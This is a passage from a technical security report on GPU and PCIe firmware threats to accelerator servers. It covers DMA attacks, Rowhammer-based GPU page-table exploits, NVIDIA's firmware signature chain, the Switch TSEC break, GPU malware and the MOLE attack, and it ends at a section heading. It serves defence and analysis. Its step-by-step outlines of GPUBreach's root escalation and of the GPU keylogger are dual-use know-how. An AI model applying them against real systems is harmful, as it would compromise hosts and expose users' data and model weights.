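| Ubuntu 16.04, Fedora 25, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1 | Off by default, with one table per device | Read and change unrelated kernel data; reach all memory through ATS |
| FreeBSD 11, TrueOS 10.3 | Off by default, with one table per device | Redirect the kernel to code of the attacker's choice |

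The attacks on macOS and FreeBSD exploited the 4 KiB page size. Both systems kept packets in structures that could also contain a pointer to a kernel function, which the kernel called when it had finished with the packet. Because the driver exposed the whole page, the device could replace the pointer and make the kernel run a function the attacker had chosen. macOS randomises the kernel's location in memory, so the device first had to work out that location from other pages that drivers had exposed. The attack failed on Linux because it kept such pointers on separate pages.

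But Linux leaked data in other ways. Its network driver requested buffers of 2 KiB, and the kernel used the other half of each page for unrelated data. On Fedora, one such page contained a table of functions for rewriting network addresses, which a malicious card could have altered to send traffic elsewhere. The device could also delay reporting that it had sent a packet. Linux then left the page exposed while reusing other parts of it, and the researchers saw VPN traffic in plain text.

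Without ATS, the device could not reach any memory until it began to behave like a working network card. When the researchers added ATS to the device's list of features, Linux turned it on automatically. The device then marked its requests as already translated and gained unrestricted access to the host's memory. ACS could have blocked those requests but was off by default. Only two of the test machines, a server and a Dell laptop, supported ATS.

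The developers responded differently. Apple disguised the function pointers with a secret value and moved some related data out of the device's reach. Microsoft introduced Kernel DMA Protection for Thunderbolt devices on new computers. Intel changed Linux to turn the IOMMU on and ATS off for Thunderbolt ports. The FreeBSD project said malicious peripherals were not then part of its threat model.

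Microsoft's and Intel's changes do little for an accelerator server, whose GPUs and network cards are inside the case. Markettos and colleagues consider compromised firmware on internal devices the main way to attack a host over PCIe. Their results may overstate what such firmware could do, because they used an FPGA, which can send any PCIe request, and an ordinary card's circuits may not allow this. For example, a card's hardware might set the ATS bit without giving the firmware control of it. Still, other researchers have attacked hosts by DMA from commercial network cards.

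### From a GPU memory fault to a root shell

In 2026 three teams took control of a host from an NVIDIA GPU by using Rowhammer, a weakness of DRAM, to cause errors in the GPU's memory. They needed only permission to run programs on the machine, not a bug in the GPU's firmware. Both hosts and GPUs use DRAM, which stores bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. If a program activates some rows often enough, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip.

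*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first showed this on a GPU, but used it only to reduce an AI model's accuracy. The 2026 attacks flip bits in the GPU's page tables. The attacker finds a weak bit in GPU memory and manipulates the driver into placing a page table there. Flipping the bit changes an address in that table to point to another page table. The attacker's program can then edit the second table as if it were its own data and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory. It can also change a field in an entry so that the entry refers to host memory.

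| Attack | GPUs with bit flips | IOMMU | Access to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, none of 8 RTX 6000 Ada cards | Must be off | Reads and writes all memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | Must be off | Root shell |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Works with it on | Root shell |

*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, tested the most cards. The team hammered each card for six hours and found an average of 1,032 flips per gigabyte of tested memory on the 16 vulnerable cards, ranging from 233 to 4,051. Only some flips were usable, because the bit had to be in the right part of a page-table entry and far enough from the rows being hammered. Once the team had chosen a suitable bit, the attack took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials to reach the host's memory. According to Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs*, the attack requires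 the IOMMU to be off.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked a higher level of the page tables than GDDRHammer did. Positive Technologies reports up to 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, and Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports 202 on an RTX A6000. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams' joint website, *GPU Memory Exploits*, confirms that GeForge reaches host memory when the IOMMU is disabled.

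An attacker who changes an entry in the GPU's page tables can make the GPU request any host address, but an IOMMU that translates and checks addresses rejects the request unless the kernel has exposed that page to the GPU. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a way around this restriction on an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory.

The researchers searched six banks of memory and found 34 bit flips, nine of which suited the attack. Preparation took about three hours per usable flip. Taking over the GPU's page tables then took 17 seconds on average.

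With access to GPU memory alone, Lin and colleagues copied weights from a server running a large language model and recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 cryptographic key exchanges. They also disabled a single branch instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's cuBLAS mathematics library held in GPU memory, which reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The IOMMU could not have prevented any of this, because it doesn't control access to memory within the GPU.

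To reach the host, the researchers used the small areas of host memory that the IOMMU lets the GPU write to. One of these areas holds a queue of messages from the GSP, the GPU's management processor, to the NVIDIA driver.

1. The attacker's program used its control of the GPU to overwrite a message in the queue and gave it a false length.
2. The driver, running on the CPU, copied the message into a buffer with room for 16 blocks. It did not check the length against that limit, so it wrote past the end of the buffer.
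3. The extra data replaced pointers that the driver used later. One of them determined where the driver would write a four-byte value.
4. The attacker chose both the location and the value, and used the write to give a process root privileges.

The IOMMU worked as designed. The GPU wrote only to memory it was allowed to write, and the driver made the forbidden write. The GPU needed a reset after the attack, but the host kept running. The attack also assumed that the attacker could locate the kernel in memory, which earlier research had shown how to do.

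Lin and colleagues found dozens of other places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it. The flaws did not depend on the GPU model. The attack on the host worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. By simulating the bit flips, they also repeated it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server GPU.

This second half of GPUBreach matters most for firmware security. An attacker who controlled the GSP's firmware would not need Rowhammer, because the GSP already writes the messages in the queue. If the driver still failed to check those messages, a compromised GPU could take over its host even with the IOMMU on. The same would apply to an H100 or B300 whose memory never suffered a bit flip.

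### Data-centre GPUs with HBM and error correction

The Rowhammer results apply much less directly to the GPUs that train frontier models. The 2026 teams flipped bits only on cards with GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstation and consumer cards. The H100 and B300 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of chips beside the processor.

They also have error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the hardware can detect and repair errors. The A6000 supports ECC too, but it is off by default because it takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. GPUBreach does not work on the A6000 with ECC on. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered A6000 or A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default, so the attack is realistic for some rented machines.

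The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams say that ECC inside the memory chips of the A100 and H100 probably masks single-bit flips. But it may not stop an attack that flips several bits at once, and other researchers have defeated ECC on the DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5 memory that CPUs use. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips, so it is unsafe to assume that HBM is immune. The study did not attack a GPU's page tables, however.

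Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on a server GPU with HBM when they wrote their 2026 paper. They also did not know what effect GPU confidential computing or NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides a GPU into isolated parts, would have. An operator of H100 or B300 servers therefore has more reason to worry about the driver's trust in the GPU than about Rowhammer.

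Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer, which lists the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations as possibly affected. In response to GDDRHammer, NVIDIA recommended making sure ECC is on for all susceptible machines.

ECC makes the bit flips harder to exploit but does not stop the driver from accepting false messages. To address this, Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver copy everything it receives from the GPU into a separate buffer and check sizes and positions before using them. This would also protect the host from a GPU with hostile firmware.

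## How an NVIDIA GPU checks its own firmware

The IOMMU limits what a compromised GPU can do to its host. To keep hostile firmware off the GPU in the first place, NVIDIA relies on a chain of signature checks. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip checks the first piece of firmware, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on. The permanent code is the root of trust, because every later check depends on it.

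### Falcon cores and their privilege levels

For about ten years, NVIDIA built the control processors in its GPUs around the Falcon, a microcontroller of its own design. Two console researchers, hexkyz and SciresM (2021), in *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, recount that it first controlled video decoding and then spread to many other parts of the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation describes three security levels for Falcon code:

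- **Heavy-secured** code can reach almost everything on the chip. The Falcon's boot ROM checks its signature before it runs.
- **Light-secured** code has fewer privileges. Heavy-secured code has to check its signature and start it.
- **Non-secured** code has the fewest privileges.

Sources differ on whether code at the lowest level, non-secured, is signed. The kernel documentation says that it usually has a signature too, and that a Falcon in heavy-secured mode loads it. A comment in the driver's source code, in a copy hosted by Google, describes it as unsigned. On the older Falcons that hexkyz and SciresM studied, the host could start non-secured code directly, so an intruder with enough privilege could run their own code on a Falcon. Security then depended on what the hardware let that code reach.

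hexkyz and SciresM also describe how these Falcons enter heavy-secured mode. Non-secured code copies the signed code into the Falcon's memory, marks it as secure, supplies the signature and jumps to it. The jump activates the boot ROM, which locks the host out of the Falcon's memory and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the signed code starts with full privileges.

### Booting an Ampere GPU

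On an Ampere GPU, the chain involves two processors, the GSP (which manages the GPU) and SEC2 (the security engine). The chain begins with FWSEC, a heavy-secured program in the VBIOS. The Linux kernel documentation, including its page *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, describes the following steps.

1. After a reset, FWSEC runs on the GSP before the host has loaded its driver. It checks the firmware for other microcontrollers, such as the one that manages power, and loads it. It also initialises the GPU's memory by overwriting it.
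2. The driver starts, reads FWSEC from the VBIOS and has the GSP load it again, this time from host memory. The boot ROM checks the signature.
3. FWSEC runs a command called FRTS, which reserves a write-protected region of GPU memory, WPR2, for power-management data. From then on, only heavy-secured code can access that region.
4. The driver loads a heavy-secured program called Booter onto SEC2, whose boot ROM checks it.
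5. Booter checks GSP-RM, the GSP's main firmware, and starts it on the GSP in light-secured mode.

SEC2 also needs light-secured firmware, which the CPU can't load and GSP-RM lacks the privileges to load. The driver therefore interrupts the GSP and has it run another heavy-secured program, which loads SEC2's firmware. The GSP then returns to running GSP-RM.

Root on the host can normally change GPU memory through the PCIe windows. Without the write-protected region, an intruder could therefore leave the signed firmware unchanged and alter the data it uses.

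An intruder with root access controls the driver, and so controls the order of these steps and the copy of FWSEC in host memory. The boot ROM would reject an altered FWSEC, but the intruder can still start genuine heavy-secured programs in unexpected circumstances and give them malformed input.

### The shorter chain in Hopper and Blackwell

The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, introduced the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that the FSP starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without help from the host. The driver waits until the FSP is ready and then sends it one message. The message contains:

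- the address in host memory of a small program called the FMC
- a hash of the FMC, a public key and a signature
- the size and location of the memory region for FRTS
- the address of the GSP's start-up settings.

The FSP checks and starts the FMC, which then checks and loads GSP-RM. The FSP reports success or failure to the driver. The kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller", while Gu and colleagues call it "First Mutable Code". The second name fits better because the FMC is a program, not a processor.

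| | Ampere | Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Boot ROMs in the Falcon cores | Boot ROM in the FSP |
| Programs the driver has to start before GSP-RM | FWSEC and Booter | FMC |
| What checks GSP-RM | Booter, on SEC2 | FMC |
| Driver's part | Extracts FWSEC and manages both the GSP and SEC2 | Waits for the FSP and sends one message |

NVIDIA removed Booter, the separate FWSEC step for FRTS, and SEC2's part in starting the GSP. Each of the removed programs ran with the highest privileges and took input from the driver, so a bug in any of them could have given those privileges to an attacker who controlled the driver. The new design leaves fewer such programs to attack and fewer steps for a hostile driver to reorder.

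The kernel documentation's diagram omits the check on the FSP's own firmware. Gu and colleagues report that the FSP's boot ROM performs this check. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller, the CEC1736, checks the firmware as well. They also found that the FSP copies the FMC before checking it, and that the FMC does the same with GSP-RM. Both images start in unprotected host memory, so if the GPU checked an image there before copying it, an intruder could replace it between the two steps.

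SEC2 is still part of the chain. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA engineer who said that the GSP starts SEC2. Their reading of the driver suggests that on Blackwell, the GSP can also start through SEC2, much as it does through the FSP. The kernel documentation describes only the FSP route, so Blackwell may have a second path that also needs scrutiny.

The message to the FSP includes the public key. The Phison drive controller accepted any key supplied with an update, and the FSP would have the same flaw unless it compared the key with a value that the driver can't change. The kernel documentation doesn't describe this comparison, but NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, which would require some such check.

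NVIDIA added these protections over several generations. It dates firmware authentication to the Volta V100, although Zhu and colleagues found that some Falcon functions required signatures as early as Maxwell. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs a chip to make it skip a check. Hopper added the FSP's root of trust and measured boot, which records what firmware the GPU has loaded so that the GPU can report it later.

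AMD and Intel document similar checks for their Linux drivers. In AMD's GPUs, a Platform Security Processor validates and loads firmware for the chip's other processors, much as the FSP and FMC do. Intel's driver can load the firmware for a video controller called the HuC, but another controller on the GPU has to authenticate that firmware.

### From Falcon to RISC-V

The Falcon was a 32-bit processor, and NVIDIA came to need 64-bit ones. In 2016 it began replacing Falcons with cores based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), each NVIDIA chipset typically has 10 to 40 of these cores. If that range holds for the B300, the eight GPUs in a DGX B300 contain 80 to 320 cores.

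Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* reports that Turing, the generation before Ampere, was the first with a RISC-V GSP. The change to RISC-V was gradual, and the Linux kernel documentation describes a RISC-V core that can also run Falcon code. Descriptions of Ampere therefore still use the Falcon's security levels.

More than 30 control applications use these cores, and RISC-V International says they share the same boot code, operating system and libraries. NVIDIA can therefore improve the security of many processors at once, but a bug in the shared code could also affect many of them.

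Zabrocki and Mitic of NVIDIA presented the security design at the Black Hat conference in 2025. Its main software component is a separation kernel, which works like a very simple hypervisor. It divides the software on a core into partitions that can't interfere with each other and that engineers can verify separately. The hardware also limits the memory each partition can reach. Zabrocki and Mitic also discussed possible future defences, such as hardware that detects invalid memory accesses and checks that stop an attacker from diverting a program's execution.

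The separation kernel is particularly important on the GSP, which has full access to the GPU's memory. When several virtual machines share a GPU, each has its own partition on the GSP. A tenant who exploited a bug in the code that handles their commands would control only their own partition, and would need a second bug, in the separation kernel or the hardware, to reach another tenant's data.

### What a valid signature proves

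A valid signature proves that someone with NVIDIA's private signing key approved the image and that nobody has changed it since. If the key has remained secret, the image came from NVIDIA.

Nertney and Mandakolathur add that once the firmware is loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. They conclude that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". This is strong protection against the methods of the Equation Group, which installed altered firmware on drives, but several problems remain.

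NVIDIA signs firmware that contains bugs it doesn't know about. An attacker who exploits one can take control while the signed code is running, without altering it. In return-oriented programming, for example, the attacker overwrites the addresses that the program uses to find its next instruction, so that it runs fragments of its own code in a harmful order.

A firmware image remains correctly signed after NVIDIA finds a bug in it, so the GPU needs a separate anti-rollback mechanism to reject it. For example, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that servers with version 1.8.0 or later of the company's Hopper firmware package cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

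The same signed firmware can run in a safe or an unsafe configuration. The Linux kernel documentation describes a way to change options, including memory error correction, confidential computing and NVLink, through the FSP without a firmware update. The GPU stores the chosen values and applies them at later starts. An owner needs attestation to know the settings as well as the firmware version.

NVIDIA is trying to reduce the first problem with mathematical proof. Bristol's *Proving Safety at Scale* reports on the same Zabrocki and Mitic talk for AdaCore, which sells tools for the SPARK programming language. In SPARK, programmers write down what each part of a program requires and guarantees, and the tools prove that certain errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, cannot occur for any input. NVIDIA has done this for selected firmware modules. If a proven module calls code in another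 language, such as C, engineers still have to test that the outside code behaves as specified.

### How researchers broke the Switch's security processor

The Nintendo Switch uses NVIDIA's Tegra X1 chip, which contains a Falcon-based security processor called the TSEC. NVIDIA designed the TSEC mainly to manage keys for copy-protected video. In 2018 researchers exploited an unrelated flaw in the chip's main boot ROM, which let them take over the console before any of Nintendo's software started. Nintendo couldn't repair the ROM, so it released an update that made the TSEC decrypt and check the console's bootloader. Attackers then had to defeat the TSEC too.

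The TSEC failed at several levels, from its firmware down to its permanent code. One signed program checked an unsigned one by calculating an authentication code over it and comparing the result with an expected value. It left the calculated code in memory that the researchers could read, and nothing protected the expected value, so they could obtain the right value for a program of their own and substitute it. The signed program also used a length from an unchecked table. With a false length, the researchers overwrote the program's stack and used return-oriented programming to gain heavy-secured privileges.

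NVIDIA and Nintendo could have fixed these bugs in a new version, but vbe0201 points out in *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* that they could not revoke the old signatures. An attacker could therefore load the vulnerable version again and obtain the same keys.

hexkyz also found a way to deceive the new firmware about its surroundings. The firmware read various hardware registers to confirm that it was running during a genuine start-up. hexkyz and colleagues turned on the chip's own IOMMU and redirected those reads to false copies, and the TSEC decrypted the bootloader for them. Nintendo fixed this a couple of months later by having the TSEC bypass the IOMMU.

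The signature scheme failed next. It used AES, a symmetric cipher, so the key that checked a signature could also create one. The key depended partly on a value that whoever loaded the code could choose. SciresM and another researcher, motezazer, found a value that let them learn the resulting key. They could then sign their own code, and the TSEC accepted it.

A future update might have closed that route, so hexkyz and SciresM attacked the TSEC's boot ROM. The ROM stored its working data in ordinary Falcon memory and did not wait for earlier DMA transfers to finish, so a transfer still running could change the data during a signature check. The hardware prevented the researchers from reading the ROM, but they worked out enough of its behaviour through repeated trials. They estimate that this took the two of them 300 to 400 hours in February 2019.

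The boot ROM attack gave the researchers NVIDIA's official signing key for the TSEC. It also let them run their own code as if it had any signature they chose. This second ability was especially damaging because the TSEC combined hardware secrets with the running program's signature to produce keys meant only for that program, and the researchers could now imitate any program. When Nintendo released an update that fixed all the software flaws the researchers knew of, they used the boot ROM attack to extract its new keys.

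The same attack worked on the Falcon that manages power in the chip's GPU, which had a different signing key. hexkyz and SciresM say the flaw affects every Falcon with the same type of cryptographic hardware and that no update can remove it.

### Lessons for data-centre GPUs

The problem extended beyond consoles. On 20 November 2021, the day after hexkyz and SciresM published their account, the US National Vulnerability Database published a closely matching entry, *CVE-2021-23201* (2021). According to the entry, a privileged user of an NVIDIA GPU or Tegra chip may be able to generate valid microcode by loading and exploiting a vulnerable version. *CVE-2021-23219* (2021), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, covers a related flaw that could expose protected information. It lists the DGX-1 and DGX-2 data-centre servers among the affected products, along with the DGX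 Station A100. The last of these is a whole system, so its listing doesn't establish that the A100 GPU itself is vulnerable.

An attacker could not simply repeat the TSEC attack on an H100. The biggest improvement is the type of signature. The H100's FMC has a 3,072-bit RSA signature, and the kernel documentation shows signatures of the same type on FWSEC in an Ampere GPU. NVIDIA signs with a private key, and the GPU needs only the public key to check the signature, so extracting every secret from the chip would not give an attacker the signing key. NVIDIA can also now revoke old firmware, which it could not do on the TSEC.

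Other weaknesses could recur. The FMC reads memory sizes supplied by the host's driver, so it has to validate them as carefully as the TSEC's firmware should have validated its table. GSP-RM has to do the same for a much larger interface. Signing these programs does not make them handle hostile input safely.

A flaw in the FSP's boot ROM would be worse, because NVIDIA could not correct it in GPUs it had already sold. The external Microchip controller could reject altered FSP firmware, but it might not detect an attacker who took control after the check. Such an attacker might also be able to falsify attestation, since the H100 derives its attestation key partly from measurements of its firmware, according to Gu and colleagues. The TSEC similarly depended on the identity of the running program, and hexkyz and SciresM defeated it by controlling what the hardware recorded as that identity.

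NVIDIA also cannot rely on attackers being unable to read its code. Two people working without pay broke the TSEC's boot ROM within a month, even though it was unreadable. An intelligence agency seeking the weights of a frontier model could assign far more people and buy GPUs to practise on. It would still need a suitable flaw in the newer design and enough access to a target server to send commands to the FSP or GSP.

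## Malware in the GPU and altered video BIOS images

Signature checks protect a GPU's firmware, but they don't apply to the programs that users run on the GPU. The term "GPU malware" can refer to either, and to ordinary malware that merely uses the GPU:

- **GPU-assisted malware** runs on the CPU and uses the GPU to do calculations or store data.
- **A malicious GPU program** runs on the GPU's main cores, and the attacker starts it through the same driver as any other GPU program.
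- **Altered firmware** runs on the GPU's control processors. The attacker puts it either in a file that the driver loads or in the card's flash memory.

Malware in the GPU and altered video BIOS images differ most in how hard they are to remove. The table applies only if the GPU accepts the altered firmware, which a current NVIDIA GPU should reject.

| | What it can reach | After its host process exits | After a GPU reset | After a reboot | After a reinstall |
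|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-assisted malware | Whatever its CPU process can reach | Stops, but may leave data in GPU memory | CPU part continues | Runs only if something on the host restarts it | Gone |
| Malicious GPU program | Its own GPU memory and host memory that the driver has mapped for it; more if it exploits a flaw | Stops | Stops | Runs only if something on the host restarts it | Gone |
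| Altered firmware loaded by the driver | Potentially all GPU memory, and host memory that the IOMMU allows | Continues | Returns if the driver loads the altered file again | Returns if the driver loads the altered file again | Gone |
| Altered firmware in flash | Potentially all GPU memory, and host memory that the IOMMU allows | Continues | Returns | Returns | Returns |

### Unpacking malware on the GPU

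Criminals first used victims' GPUs for their computing power. McAfee Labs (2015) reported that Trojans had been mining Bitcoin on infected machines' GPUs for at least four years.

Researchers had meanwhile shown that a GPU could also help malware avoid antivirus software. Malware authors often "pack" their code, which means that they encrypt it and add a small routine to decrypt it when it runs. Vasiliadis, Polychronakis and Ioannidis, in *GPU-Assisted Malware* (2010), moved the decryption to the GPU:

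1. The malware's CPU code reserves a block of host memory that the GPU can also access, and copies the packed code into it.
2. It starts a GPU program that decrypts the code in place.
3. The CPU runs the decrypted code.

The prototype malware required only an ordinary user account and a GPU that supported CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general-purpose programs. It used very simple encryption, but a real attacker could choose a method that runs quickly on a GPU and slowly on a CPU-based scanner. Analysts also often ran suspicious files in virtual machines, where the malware would not have run because the simulated graphics cards did not support CUDA at the time.

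A scanner can find the decrypted code because it ends up in host memory, so Vasiliadis and colleagues built a version that decrypts one function at a time and re-encrypts it with a new random key when the function finishes. The keys stay in GPU memory that the CPU can't normally read. The researchers accepted that a determined analyst could still recover all the code.

They also considered malware that would run entirely on the GPU, with no CPU process, but treated it as speculation. GPUs of that period could run only one task at a time, so such a program would have frozen the display.

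### The GPU keylogger

A GPU program can normally read only the host memory that the driver has made available to it. Ladakis, Koromilas and colleagues got around this restriction to record what a user typed, as described in *You Can Type, but You Can’t Hide* (2013). They tested their keylogger on a Linux desktop with two NVIDIA graphics cards.

1. The attacker, who needs administrator rights for this step, loads a kernel module that searches host memory for the keyboard's buffer. On a 32-bit system the search took at most about 3.2 seconds.
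2. The module edits the page table of a process that the attacker controls, so that one of the process's pages points to the keyboard buffer.
3. The process asks CUDA to give the GPU access to that page. CUDA treats the page as the process's own memory and agrees.
4. The process releases the page, and the attacker removes the kernel module. The GPU keeps its access.
5. Every 90 milliseconds, the process starts a short GPU program that reads the eight-byte buffer and saves any keystrokes in GPU memory.

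Even a fast typist holds each key down for about 100 milliseconds, so the keylogger could catch every key press. It used about 0.1% of the CPU's time. Once it was running, the kernel's code was unchanged and the suspicious page-table entry was gone, so a tool checking the kernel for tampering would have found little.

Ladakis and colleagues named two limitations of their attack. The attacker needs administrator rights once, and a CPU process has to keep starting the GPU program, so the logging stops if an administrator kills that process. The process was smaller than 4 KB, and they suggested hiding it inside a legitimate one.

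An attacker could use the same method to monitor other pages of host memory on an accelerator server, where nobody types secrets on an attached keyboard. Ladakis and colleagues planned to look for cryptographic keys next. The IOMMU would probably not prevent this monitoring, because the GPU gets its access through NVIDIA's driver, and the kernel would add the page to the IOMMU's table as it would for a legitimate request. Keeping intruders out of the kernel is the more reliable defence.

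### Jellyfish and the claim of undetectable malware

In May 2015 a group of anonymous developers, Team Jellyfish, attracted wide press coverage for three projects:

- Jellyfish was a rootkit for Linux. It used LD_PRELOAD, a Linux feature that loads a chosen library ahead of others and so lets it intercept a program's calls.
- Demon was a keylogger based on the 2013 research.
- WIN_JELLY was a remote access tool for Windows that stored executable code in GPU memory.

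The developers said their malware had several advantages over ordinary malware: no tools existed for analysing GPU malware, the GPU could read host memory by DMA, and the malware persisted through a warm reboot, in which the machine restarts without losing power. CIO's *New Linux rootkit leverages GPUs for stealth* reported a stronger claim, that malicious data remained in GPU memory after a shutdown. This is implausible if the machine stays off, because graphics card memory needs power to keep its contents.

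Jellyfish was less impressive than its press coverage suggested. Help Net Security's *GPU-based malware is real, say developers of PoC rootkit and keylogger* quotes the developers as admitting that the code was incomplete and buggy.

McAfee Labs examined the claims with help from graphics engineers at Intel, which then owned McAfee. It raised these objections:

- **Host memory.** A GPU program needs a parent process on the CPU. To give the GPU access to the operating system's critical memory, the attacker also needs kernel privileges, and existing kernel protections make those hard to obtain.
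- **Deleted files.** The attacker can delete the installation files and end the parent process, but the GPU program is then an orphan. By default, Windows resets the graphics card after two seconds. An attacker can lengthen that limit, but security software can detect the change.
- **Persistence.** Only stored data survives the reboot. Malware on the host has to start again, fetch the code from GPU memory and run it, so the attacker still needs a way to persist outside the GPU.
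- **Missing tools.** McAfee agreed that few forensic tools existed for GPUs. It argued that security software could still detect the malware from its traces on the host.

These objections convincingly counter the claim that the malware was undetectable, but they don't show that it was easy to detect. McAfee accepted that moving code to the GPU left less for security software to find.

Some of the objections are also weaker for accelerator servers. McAfee pointed out that a long-running GPU program makes a desktop unresponsive, but may go unnoticed on a machine with several GPUs or no display. An eight-GPU server typically has no display. It also usually runs Linux, so the Windows time limit doesn't apply. Programs that occupy a GPU for days are normal on these servers, so an administrator would have to notice an unfamiliar process using the GPU, or a familiar one using more of it than expected.

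WIN_JELLY's method of storing code in GPU memory should work less well on newer hardware. On an Ampere GPU, the signed start-up program FWSEC overwrites the GPU's memory after a reset, which would erase any code an attacker had left there.

Later attacks made malicious GPU programs more dangerous by removing the need for administrator rights. Tenable's *CVE-2023-4969* describes a flaw on several GPU architectures that lets one GPU program read data that another user's program left in local memory, a small, fast store inside the GPU. GPUBreach, a more serious attack from 2026, used memory faults and driver bugs to gain root on the host. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of its researchers, warned in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* that a downloaded game or AI model could be enough to start such an attack. Neither attack altered the GPU's firmware,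 so checking the firmware's signature would not have stopped them.

### Hobbyists and the VBIOS

Most people who have altered GPU firmware did it to make their own graphics cards faster. Besides code, the VBIOS contains settings for clock speed, voltage, power limits and fan speed. Until about 2013, owners could edit these settings with free tools such as NiBiTor and write the modified image to the card's flash.

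According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023), NVIDIA began blocking altered video BIOS images in the Maxwell generation of GeForce cards. A Falcon security processor on the chip prevented the GPU from starting with unauthorised firmware. NVIDIA's flashing tool, NVFlash, also checked whether an image had a valid signature and was meant for that model of card.

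In August 2023 two hobbyists independently released altered copies of NVFlash, called OMGVflash and NVflashk. TechPowerUp inspected both and found only a few changes to the original program, all to bypass its checks. What an owner could do with them depended on the generation of the card:

- On cards up to the Turing generation of 2018, TechPowerUp reported that owners could install a VBIOS they had edited themselves.
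- On the newer Ampere and Ada cards, owners could only "cross-flash", which means installing an unmodified, correctly signed VBIOS from a different card. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* gave readers similar advice.

Cross-flashing is useful to enthusiasts. For example, some later RTX 4090 cards were limited to 1.07 volts, and an owner could restore the earlier 1.1-volt limit by installing another card's image. But that image must still be signed with NVIDIA's private key, so the headline's "signature lock broken" is wrong for Ampere and Ada. The tools bypassed the check that an image belonged to a particular model, but they didn't let anyone run their own code.

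The claim about Turing is also less certain than TechPowerUp's article suggests. A participant in *(omg)vflash*, the forum thread started by Deleted member 218758, wrote that certificates were still a problem on those cards. A patched flashing tool changes only what the host will write to flash, and the GPU's boot ROM still checks signed programs when the card starts. If edited images do work on Turing cards, the start-up check presumably doesn't cover every part of the image. An owner might then be able to change a power limit but not the code that runs on the security processor.

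Someone with root on a server could use a cross-flashing tool to install a signed image with unsuitable power or fan settings, making the card unreliable. They could also install an old signed image with a known bug, unless anti-rollback prevented it. But to hide a working implant in the VBIOS, they would need to get hostile code past the start-up check or find a bug in how signed code reads unsigned data. TechPowerUp described the tools only for GeForce cards, so it's unclear from its results whether even cross-flashing would work on an H100.

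### MOLE, an attack on unverified firmware

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, contain a small microcontroller that schedules work and manages resources. The kernel driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file when the GPU starts. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *MOLE* that the GPU did not verify this file.

An attacker who can replace the file usually controls the kernel already, and on many systems could read the GPU's data without MOLE. However, MOLE also defeated systems designed to keep data safe from a compromised kernel. Lu and colleagues studied trusted execution environments (protected areas for sensitive code and data) that use the CPU's security hardware to protect work on the GPU, such as StrongBox, CAGE and MyTEE. In these systems, a small trusted component encrypts data while it passes through the untrusted driver. When the component decrypts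 the data for the GPU, it also blocks the rest of the system from reading that memory.

The designers of these systems had treated the microcontroller as just another part of the GPU, so they left it with access to the protected memory. Lu and colleagues tested this access by altering the firmware to write a recognisable value, first to normal memory and then to protected memory. Both writes succeeded.

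1. The attacker, with control of the kernel, loads altered firmware when the GPU starts.
2. The firmware waits for the interrupt that announces a new task. By then, the trusted component has decrypted the data.
3. The firmware reads the protected memory and copies the data to a place the attacker can reach, or changes the result of the computation.

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), which proposes a defence, gives MOLE's extraction rate as more than 40 MB/s, with negligible effect on the GPU's speed. At 40 MB/s, an attacker could copy an 8 GB model in 200 seconds. Hasan also describes how the altered firmware could tamper with AI inference, for example by making a model misclassify an image while everything else looked normal. The owner of the data would get a wrong answer from a system that was supposed to guarantee correct computation.

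The way Arm distributes the firmware adds to the risk. Lu and colleagues explain that Arm supplies it under non-disclosure agreements to device makers, who pass it on to developers and users. It is closed source, so outsiders can't audit it. Some makers put the file on GitHub, where an attacker could trick users into downloading a fake copy.

There is little evidence for Hasan's suggestion that MOLE's attack surface extends to cloud accelerators. Lu and colleagues contrast Mali with NVIDIA's GPUs, which have a secure processor that verifies firmware, and with AMD's, which do not accept modified firmware for their scheduler. MOLE is better evidence of how much control an attacker would gain by defeating those checks, because Mali's microcontroller has much the same role as the GSP in an NVIDIA GPU.

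### The FAARM defence

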